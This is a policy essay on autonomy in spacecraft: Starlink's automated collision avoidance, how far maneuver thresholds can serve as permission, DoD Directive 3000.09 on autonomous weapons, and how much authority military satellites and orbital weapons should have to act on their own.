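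Poor data from operators causes trouble well beyond those two events. SpaceX complains that many operators publish no predicted paths, publish them only before a maneuver, or stop publishing them for long periods. Chinese and Russian operators often provide neither paths nor contact details. Some files contain obvious errors that software can easily catch, such as showing a satellite in a stable circular orbit as reentering the atmosphere.

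Files that understate uncertainty are more dangerous because they look normal. If the true combined uncertainty in the example is 200 m but the other operator's figures reduce it to 100 m, the calculated collision probability drops from 5.5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 million, and the Starlink satellite does not move. The software has followed its rule correctly, and a person approving each maneuver would have seen the same low probability.

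Avoidance maneuvers can also cancel each other out when both satellites move. Suppose one satellite is due to pass 50 m above another. If each operator expects the other to hold course and lowers its own satellite by 500 m, the two will still pass 50 m apart. Operators avoid this by agreeing on who moves. NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move out of the way, while NASA would announce its own maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then carry them out as planned.

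Hejduk and colleagues found that such arrangements fail between two automated fleets that both plan only hours ahead, because neither can learn the other's plans in time. They designed a service that compares new paths within a minute and shows each dangerous conjunction on a shared board, where an operator can claim or refuse responsibility for moving. They rejected having a central authority assign responsibility because they concluded that operators from different countries would never submit to one. Licensing agencies could instead audit afterwards which operators had moved and which had refused.

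NASA tested the idea with Starling, a group of four small satellites that also plan their own maneuvers. NASA reports that Starling used SpaceX's screening service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver. Operators usually arrange such maneuvers by phone and email, which can take several days. The test resolved only one close approach, but it addressed a danger that neither fleet could remove by improving its own software.

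### Whether a threshold can give permission

Burak Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, an essay published in September, that a probability is an estimate that depends on a model, tracking quality and assumptions about the objects' size, and does not authorize any action. If software moves a satellite whenever the estimate crosses a threshold, Oktenli writes, it has "converted a measurement into a mandate", and the human judgment is hidden in settings that somebody chose months or years earlier.

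Two conjunctions with the same collision probability may call for different responses, for example if one involves a crewed spacecraft, old data or a satellite that is nearly out of fuel. At the European Space Agency, several teams start to prepare a maneuver when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000, and the decision to carry it out comes later. Oktenli wants designers to keep three layers separate. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be, the decision layer compares the options, and the authority layer sets out which kinds of maneuver the machine may start by itself and who can withdraw that permission.

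One reply is that people do authorize Starlink's maneuvers, by approving the policy in advance instead of each burn. Somebody at SpaceX chose the risk threshold of 3 in 10 million, and the company reported it to its regulator. John Horack, a professor of aerospace policy, told Durrett in *Autonomy On Orbit* that he expects satellites in general to work within "an envelope and boundary condition set by people on the ground". Oktenli accepts much of this argument. He says that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous, and he would allow minor, reversible maneuvers within limits set beforehand. But he fears that an organization will adopt a risk setting without noticing that it has granted authority.

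Advance approval is therefore meaningful only if the people who give it know what they are approving, including how the threshold will affect the fleet's maneuvers. They cannot work this out from the threshold alone. With *σ* at 200 m, the usual threshold moves a satellite when the predicted miss is under about 450 m, and Starlink's does so under about 820 m. The number of objects that pass within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so Starlink's threshold, though 333 times lower, causes only about 3.3 times as many maneuvers. The difference is much greater for objects with an uncertainty of 1,000 m, because the usual threshold never triggers a maneuver for them.

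They also need to add up the risk that remains after each maneuver. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and that Starlink could reach its millionth maneuver by June 2027. If the chances are independent, a million maneuvers would give a 63% chance of at least one collision. That figure is probably too high, since the software looks for a path with a risk below 3 in 10 million, but even at exactly that level the chance would be 26%. A risk that is negligible for one satellite may not be negligible for the whole fleet, and only the people who set the policy are in a position to see the total.

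The policy also has to cover bad data. Oktenli proposes "authority contraction," in which the machine's authority shrinks when data are old, models give conflicting results or the other satellite may maneuver. The machine could still keep watching, ask for new observations or carry out the safest response that people had already approved for such cases. This is sensible for maneuvers with serious consequences but less convincing for minor ones, because handing the decision to a person takes time and does not improve the data. For Starlink, an approved rule to move early when tracking is poor may be safer than a rule to ask a person.

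Operators also need to plan exceptions in advance. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes one for the International Space Station and China's Tiangong, which people had already decided need more protection than a probability threshold provides. The company plans its satellites' routes weeks ahead to stay out of a zone around each station. The zone extends 5 km up and down, 40 km to each side and 1,000 km ahead and behind. Automatic avoidance is only an additional layer of protection.

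Finally, approval goes out of date. Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, and its yearly maneuvers more than tripled. SpaceX has applied to raise the total to 100,000. Even with unchanged code, a policy approved for the 2024 fleet would have very different results in a fleet of that size.

### What changes for a military satellite

A Starlink satellite reveals little when it maneuvers to avoid a collision. The threshold for maneuvering is public, the satellite is one of thousands, and customers rarely notice. Military satellites are fewer, and the consequences of moving one can matter far more than the fuel used. An imaging satellite that moves may miss its only pass over a target that day. The maneuver may also show an opponent how much the satellite can maneuver. If the satellite avoids an object missing from the public catalog, it reveals that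 the United States is tracking that object.

An avoidance maneuver can also look hostile. If an American satellite climbs to avoid debris and its new path takes it close to a Chinese satellite, Chinese operators would see the approach but might not know about the debris. Announcing the maneuver would help, and NASA recommends that operators publish their satellites' predicted paths for the next seven days, including all known maneuvers. Military operators often have good reason to keep this information secret, but doing so removes some of what makes automatic avoidance safe between civilian fleets.

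Collision avoidance between rivals can become routine. Starlink satellites maneuvered 1,057 times in six months, about once every four hours, to avoid a single satellite of China's Yaogan-36 group, which Western analysts generally regard as military. Bela (2026) reports in *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* that the two sides do complain about each other's satellites. But a maneuver that repeatedly follows a published rule is hard to mistake for a threat, an advantage of automation that would be lost if the threshold were secret.

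The greatest difference is that the other spacecraft may be coming close on purpose. The probability formula treats a miss distance as a prediction with random errors, which suits debris because debris can't maneuver. A controlled satellite can make a burn at any time, so a probability of 2 in 100 million based on its present path is a poor guide to where it will be in six hours. The 2025 encounter, in which the miss distance fell from 9,000 m to 60 m, may have been the result of carelessness, but a deliberate approach could have produced the same data.

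An opponent could also exploit a fixed rule. To keep an imaging satellite from photographing a port on Tuesday, it could send a spacecraft on a path that would cross the satellite's maneuver threshold that morning. The satellite would move, and would move again if the opponent repeated the approach the next week. Each maneuver would be correct as collision avoidance, but the opponent would control when the satellite worked and how fast it used its fuel. An operator might become suspicious by the third time. Software could also flag the repetition, but only if somebody had anticipated the trick. Oktenli would require stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval where intent is ambiguous, and the case for that is much stronger for a satellite like this one than for Starlink.

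### How military operators approve maneuvers

Air Force Space Command's *Satellite Operations* (2014), an instruction for the units that flew the Air Force's satellites, sets out a chain of approval for avoiding collisions. When a unit learns of a close approach, it asks the military's space operations center to assess it and works out a course of action. Once the course is approved, the unit carries it out as directed by the joint command for space or by whoever holds tactical control of the satellite. The unit's "satellite control authority" lets it send the spacecraft day-to-day commands, but the direction to dodge comes from people higher in the chain.

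The instruction predates the Space Force, which has taken over these units, and names several commands that no longer exist. It is unclear whether the same chain applies in 2026, or whether any military satellite may now avoid a collision by itself.

The old rules already made room for urgent action. In an emergency that required an immediate decision, a unit could do what was necessary to make a satellite safe, as long as it kept higher headquarters informed. Air Force Space Command also told units to check every malfunction for signs of hostile action. Together these provisions suggest how the service might delegate avoidance without giving up control of the sensitive cases:

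| The other object | What the calculation can assume | A reasonable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Debris or a dead satellite | It will follow its orbit | In advance, within limits on fuel and lost mission time |
| A working satellite whose operator has agreed who moves | It will keep to its announced path | In advance, for as long as the agreement lasts |
| A working satellite whose operator shares nothing | It may move at any time | By a person, for each maneuver |

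Commanders could suspend the first two during a crisis or an important observation. Evading an attacker is a different decision because it requires judging hostile intent.

The table works only if operators know what the other object is, and often they don't. The Space Force tracks many analyst objects, whose origin is uncertain, and inconsistent radar tracking of one such object caused one of Starlink's 22 failures. Treating them all as debris would allow quick automatic avoidance, but a spacecraft that stayed quiet could hide among them. A person would have to review many harmless fragments if every analyst object were treated as a possible spacecraft. Operators could start by treating as debris the fragments they have tracked for years without seeing a maneuver.

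## Who decides on weapons and defensive maneuvers in orbit

Software can decide whether to dodge debris by comparing the probability of a collision with a threshold. Before a satellite dodges another country's spacecraft or fires on it, somebody has to judge what that country intends, and a wrong judgment can start a conflict. American policy covers in some detail how senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it, but it barely addresses unarmed satellites that move out of the way by themselves.

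### What directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank candidates and choose when to fire.

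In orbit, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how an operator words an order. A jammer is semi-autonomous if it is ordered to act against one named satellite at whatever moment works best, but autonomous if it is ordered to act against any satellite that comes within 50 km, because a general class of targets doesn't count as a selected target.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Department doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, since the 2012 version of the directive had the same ambiguity. The department may have kept the phrase for diplomatic reasons. It has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

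The directive's other requirements mostly determine what the phrase means in practice. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and how to switch the weapon off. The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

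None of this requires a person to approve each shot. With an autonomous weapon, people exercise much of their judgment earlier, when they choose what it may attack, where and for how long.

Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve a weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In this review, the officials check, among other things, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military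 need.

The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change so that they "substantially differ" from the approved ones and fall outside the approval. This rule is hard to apply to a machine learning system because retraining can change the errors it makes, and the directive does not define how much difference is substantial.

Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not prohibit "any particular weapon system" and does not cover laboratory research or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare notes that the mistaken belief that it bans some weapons is widespread, even inside the Defense Department.

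### How the exemptions work in orbit

The department does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, or for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. It also exempts certain defensive weapons that attack objects, as long as an operator supervises them and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. These may protect bases and crewed platforms against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. They may also protect uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels".

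The defensive exemptions suit a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. For spacecraft they give some odd results:

| System | Likely treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Unarmed satellite that evades by itself | The directive does not apply |
| Jammer that an operator points at a chosen satellite | No senior review |
| Jammer that selects its own targets | Probably no senior review, if the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons covers it |
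| Supervised interceptor that guards an uncrewed satellite | No senior review, if a satellite counts as a "vehicle" |
| Interceptor that can select targets and fire after losing contact | Senior review |

The exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on human judgment, testing and legality. The directive sets no comparable requirements for the unarmed satellite, although its evasive burns can look hostile. In the last row, the defensive exemption does not apply because no operator can supervise a weapon that is out of contact.

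### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version seems to have been published, so the 2023 version is the latest available. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued an update without publishing it.

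The memorandum holds commanders accountable and calls for AI that people can control, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition describes a human on the loop, so an update that matched it would not have to require human approval of each action.

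The definitions may change too. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would matter for planning tools like those in the Air Force's MASH experiment. None of them fires anything, so the directive probably doesn't cover them, but together they can choose the action, the weapon and the plan.

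In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would spell out what human judgment requires (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The legislation would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

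The House committee's version was less detailed, and the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would win final passage. The Senate committee's version would also give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

More rules would help only if programs followed them. Officials have acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines, a congressional watchdog reported in October (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

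### Doctrine, and weapons already in orbit

The Space Force wrote its doctrine on delegation for human subordinates, who can ask what an order means or refuse an illegal one. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 essay in The Space Review, argues that the service's main doctrine document defines orbital warfare but does not specify who holds authority over autonomous systems. Its example is Jackal, a maneuverable spacecraft made by True Anomaly. If a Jackal approached a hostile satellite on its own initiative, the doctrine would not establish who had authorized the approach or who would answer for the consequences.

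That gap became more pressing on September 14, when Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. When asked for details, Meink said the phrase had been "very well thought out" and did not rephrase it, according to Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said this was the first time any government official had publicly acknowledged a purpose-built weapon in space. She thought Meink might mean jammers.

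According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026), Meink did not disclose whether the weapons are kinetic, meaning they do damage by impact. The answer affects the risk of debris. It also affects which rules apply, because a jammer could be exempt from the senior review that an autonomous interceptor might need. Meink also did not say how much the weapons do on their own.

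International law leaves most of this open. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not jammers or interceptors. The United States has pledged not to conduct anti-satellite tests that create debris, but the pledge does not cover use in war. Meanwhile, interceptors for the Golden Dome missile defense program have gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in under a year, according to Meink.

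Since the disclosure, an operator in China or another country who sees an unfamiliar American craft approaching has an official reason to think it could be armed. Samson worries that China and Russia will use the statement to justify weapons of their own, and that the United States would lose most from a conflict in orbit because it depends most on satellites.

### The proposal for an authority architecture

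Under a proposal in The Space Review, the Space Force would settle in advance which decisions a spacecraft may make alone, on what legal basis, and who is accountable. The proposed "authority architecture" has three parts.

Doctrine would set thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may act on its own, and would assign responsibility for mistakes. A threshold might be a distance, a closing speed or the loss of contact with the ground. The hard part is choosing the values, which the essay does not do.

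Engineers would then build the limits into hardware and software from the start, because adding them to expensive satellites later could fail. For example, a weapon's power supply could stay locked until a valid code arrived from the ground. A software limit is easier to change than a hardware one, but it is also easier for a programming error or an intruder to remove.

Finally, the spacecraft would keep a tamper-proof record of every decision it made out of contact, for commanders to review later. One way to build such a record is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

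fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is a function that turns any amount of data into a short code, and changing even one character of the data gives a completely different code. If someone alters entry 40, every fingerprint from 40 on changes, so operators who already hold fingerprint 60 can detect the alteration.

But an intruder who controls the spacecraft could rewrite every entry recorded since the last fingerprint reached the ground. Jamming blocks the fingerprints, so the record is least secure when the spacecraft is most likely to act alone. It would help if a separate, protected chip signed each entry as it was written. The record would also need to include the sensor data behind each decision. On the LIME satellite, engineers found a log of choices hard to interpret without the telemetry behind them.

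A commander can use even a perfect record only afterward, to correct the thresholds or discipline someone. The record can't be used to recall a weapon, and it is lost with the satellite if an attack succeeds.

### Whether physics rules out human control

The essay opens with a hostile craft closing on an early warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit. The satellite has "mere seconds" to respond, and a "massive light-time delay" makes human control physically impossible. The delay is in fact small. Geosynchronous satellites are about 35,800 km above the equator, and light travels about 300,000 km per second:

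35,800 / 300,000 ≈ 0.12 seconds

Sending a warning to the ground and a command back takes about a quarter of a second, roughly as long as a person takes to react to a light. It takes slightly longer if the ground station isn't directly below the satellite.

The claim of "mere seconds" is also doubtful for an approaching spacecraft. Craft in similar geosynchronous orbits usually move slowly relative to each other. One that drifts a degree along the orbit each day closes at about 8.5 m/s and needs more than three hours to cover 100 km. A craft closing at 100 m/s, which would take a lot of fuel, is only a kilometer away when ten seconds remain, and by then somebody has missed or postponed an earlier decision.

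Autonomy would hardly save the satellite at that point. Suppose it has a mass of 3,000 kg and thrusters that deliver 40 newtons. In ten seconds at full thrust it moves

½ × (40 / 3,000) × 10² ≈ 0.7 meters

which is less than its own width.

Some threats leave only seconds to respond. A laser or a jammer takes effect almost at once, and a projectile fired from 10 km away at 500 m/s arrives in 20 seconds. It makes sense for a shutter that protects a sensor from a laser to close automatically, without waiting for human approval.

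When another craft approaches a satellite, people and organizations usually account for most of the response time. Guardians have to notice the craft, perhaps through cloud or in daylight, work out what it is, discuss what it might be doing and get approval from higher up. Loss of contact with the satellite can also delay a response, but this matters less in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays over the same region and one ground station can remain in touch with it all the time. Signals reach satellites in low orbit in milliseconds, but those satellites are often out of contact.

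The essay's case is strongest on jamming, because a satellite that can't receive commands has to rely on whatever authority it already has. But the satellite can't easily distinguish jamming from a broken antenna. If it gains permission to use force when it loses contact, an opponent can trigger that permission by jamming it, or a fault can trigger it by accident. A rule that removes permission when contact is lost would let the opponent disarm the satellite by jamming it.

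The least bad option is probably to give a satellite that loses contact some freedom to protect itself by closing shutters or moving away, but no new authority to jam or attack. This would leave it somewhat more exposed to a well-prepared attacker, but it would prevent a radio fault from starting a war.

### An unknown craft near a warning satellite

Suppose telescopes find an unknown craft 100 km from an American missile warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, closing at 20 m/s. If its path is roughly straight, it will arrive in 83 minutes. Guardians take 10 minutes to confirm the track and 5 to assess it. Their superiors take 15 minutes to approve a response, and preparing the command takes another 5. The whole process takes 35 minutes, including a quarter of a second for signal travel. The craft is then still 58 km and 48 minutes away.

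That is enough time for a useful maneuver. With the same thrusters as before, the satellite could change its speed by 1 m/s in 75 seconds and be nearly 3 km from its original path when the craft arrived. If the craft instead sped up to 120 m/s at a distance of 50 km, it would arrive in 7 minutes, before a 35-minute approval process could finish.

The possible responses differ too much for one rule to cover them all. The approvals in the last column are suggestions, and do not describe current American practice:

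| Response | How quickly it must start | Reversible? | Risk of escalation | Who could authorize it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert crews and commanders | Seconds | Yes | Low if it stays internal | The unit, in advance; software then sends it every time |
| Turn a spare sensor toward the craft | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Low | The unit, in advance; the crew decides if it would interrupt missile warning |
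| Move away | Minutes to hours | Partly; the fuel is gone | Moderate | The satellite's commander, in advance for small burns in safe directions; otherwise a person at the time |
| Jam the craft's radio link | Minutes | The jamming stops at once, but its political effects may not | High | A combatant commander, for one named craft and a few hours |
| Attack the craft | Minutes | No | Very high | A combatant commander or civilian leaders, at the time |

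An alert can still mislead everyone who receives it if the software reports an "attack" when it has detected only an approach. It would be better for the software to report the distance, speed and uncertainty, and let people decide whether to call the approach an attack.

Moving a satellite away from an unknown object adds distance and also helps commanders identify the object, because debris wouldn't follow. If the object adjusts its path twice to match the satellite's, commanders learn that it is under control and that its operator is interested in the satellite, though the operator may only want photographs. But each maneuver uses fuel and may interrupt the satellite's watch for missiles. An opponent about to launch missiles might want that interruption, so commanders would need to know whether other satellites could cover the gap.

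Jamming can backfire, even though it may look like the moderate choice. If the craft is flying itself, cutting its radio link won't stop it and will leave its owner unable to call it off, as DART's controllers were.

An attack would probably leave debris, and in geosynchronous orbit there is no air to drag it down. The fragments could damage the warning satellite that the attack was meant to protect. An attack near a warning satellite also carries a nuclear risk, since both sides know that a country planning a nuclear strike might begin by disabling the other's warning system.

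How sure must commanders be before they act? Let *p* be the chance that the craft is hostile, *B* the benefit of a response if it is, and *C* the cost of that response if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In a hypothetical case, the satellite is worth 100 units and each response would save it. If a needless evasion loses 1 unit, evasion is worthwhile once the probability of hostility, *p*, exceeds about 1%. If needless jamming loses 25 units, the threshold is 20%, and if a needless attack loses 900, it is 90%. A commander who thinks there is a 30% chance of hostility should move the satellite, might jam, and should not attack.

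Software might help to estimate the probability that a spacecraft is hostile, although it would have few reliable examples of opponents' intentions to learn from. People have to make the political judgment of how serious it would be to wrongly attack another country's spacecraft, even if a machine later does the arithmetic.

### Law, responsibility and context

The law of armed conflict requires people to make several judgments before an attack. They may aim only at military objectives. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions to reduce that harm. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with these rules.

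These judgments are difficult for satellites because one communications satellite may carry both military orders and calls for ambulances. Software could estimate how many calls a jammer would block, but deciding whether that harm is "excessive" requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. In the scenario, war may also not have begun, so commanders must first decide whether the approach justifies self-defense.

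People may know things that no sensor measures, as Petrov did in 1983. A satellite's owner may have told an American diplomat that morning that it had lost control of the satellite, or the two governments may be in delicate talks.

Responsibility is another reason to involve people, since a court can try a commander but not a neural network. Yet if a weapon passes every review and then attacks something nobody expected it to, it may be hard to show that any one person was at fault, because the designers, testers, reviewers and commander each made a small part of the decision.

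The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how their organizations use AI, and The Space Review also argues that nobody can delegate command responsibility to a machine. Commanders should be accountable, but naming a responsible person doesn't give that person control. For example, an operator with ten seconds to stop a weapon would take the blame for a choice others had made. It seems fairer to hold the people who set the weapon's limits responsible, if they had the time and information to set them well.

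### When people may judge worse

Human operators do not always exercise careful moral judgment. Night shifts and boredom wear satellite crews down, and the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted their machines despite having the final say. Fear or anger may also make a person want to strike back. Software has neither emotion, and it applies the same limit at any hour. It could also block an operator's mistaken command, as the STARS filter can.

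This is a better argument against leaving a strike to one tired junior officer than for leaving it to software. In the 83-minute scenario, there is time to wake somebody senior, ask for a second opinion and telephone the craft's owner. Rested people can also write the limits beforehand and test them against many imagined cases, which preserves some of their judgment even when events move quickly. These limits should expire, though, because one that made sense during a quiet month may be reckless during a crisis.

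When both sides automate, an error by one side's software can cause an error by the other's. Suppose an American satellite moves away from a Chinese inspector and toward a second Chinese satellite, whose software classifies the approach as an attack and starts jamming. The American software then treats the jamming as confirmation that the inspector was hostile. All this could happen within a minute, with each program following its rules. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the next step, both governments have a chance to notice the mistake.

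The Senate committee seems to share Bainbridge's concern that automation erodes the skills people need when they have to take over. Its draft would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the upkeep of "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association.

### Views from outside the United States

Many governments and campaigners at the UN talks prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but "control" suggests that a person can still affect the outcome.

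The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It also recommended limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons' use, and requiring supervision that lets a person intervene in time. The ban on targeting people would not cover an autonomous interceptor aimed at an uncrewed satellite, but these limits would.

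China proposed a much narrower ban in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It classed a weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, could not be stopped once started, and met certain other conditions. By that standard, a jammer with an off switch would be acceptable even if it chose its own targets.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement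 released after the talks included that agreement.

A written commitment to keep humans "involved" could mean that a person approves each shot or that a person set a threshold six months earlier. The United States and China were more precise in November 2024, when the White House's written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over one specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The two countries could easily write a similar sentence about attacks on missile warning satellites, but neither could readily check whether the other's software complied.

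A channel for talking during an incident may be more immediately useful. The United States announced one for AI incidents after an earlier summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). In the scenario, an American officer could use the remaining 48 minutes to ask whether the craft is Chinese and whether anyone is controlling it, if the channel reaches someone who knows.
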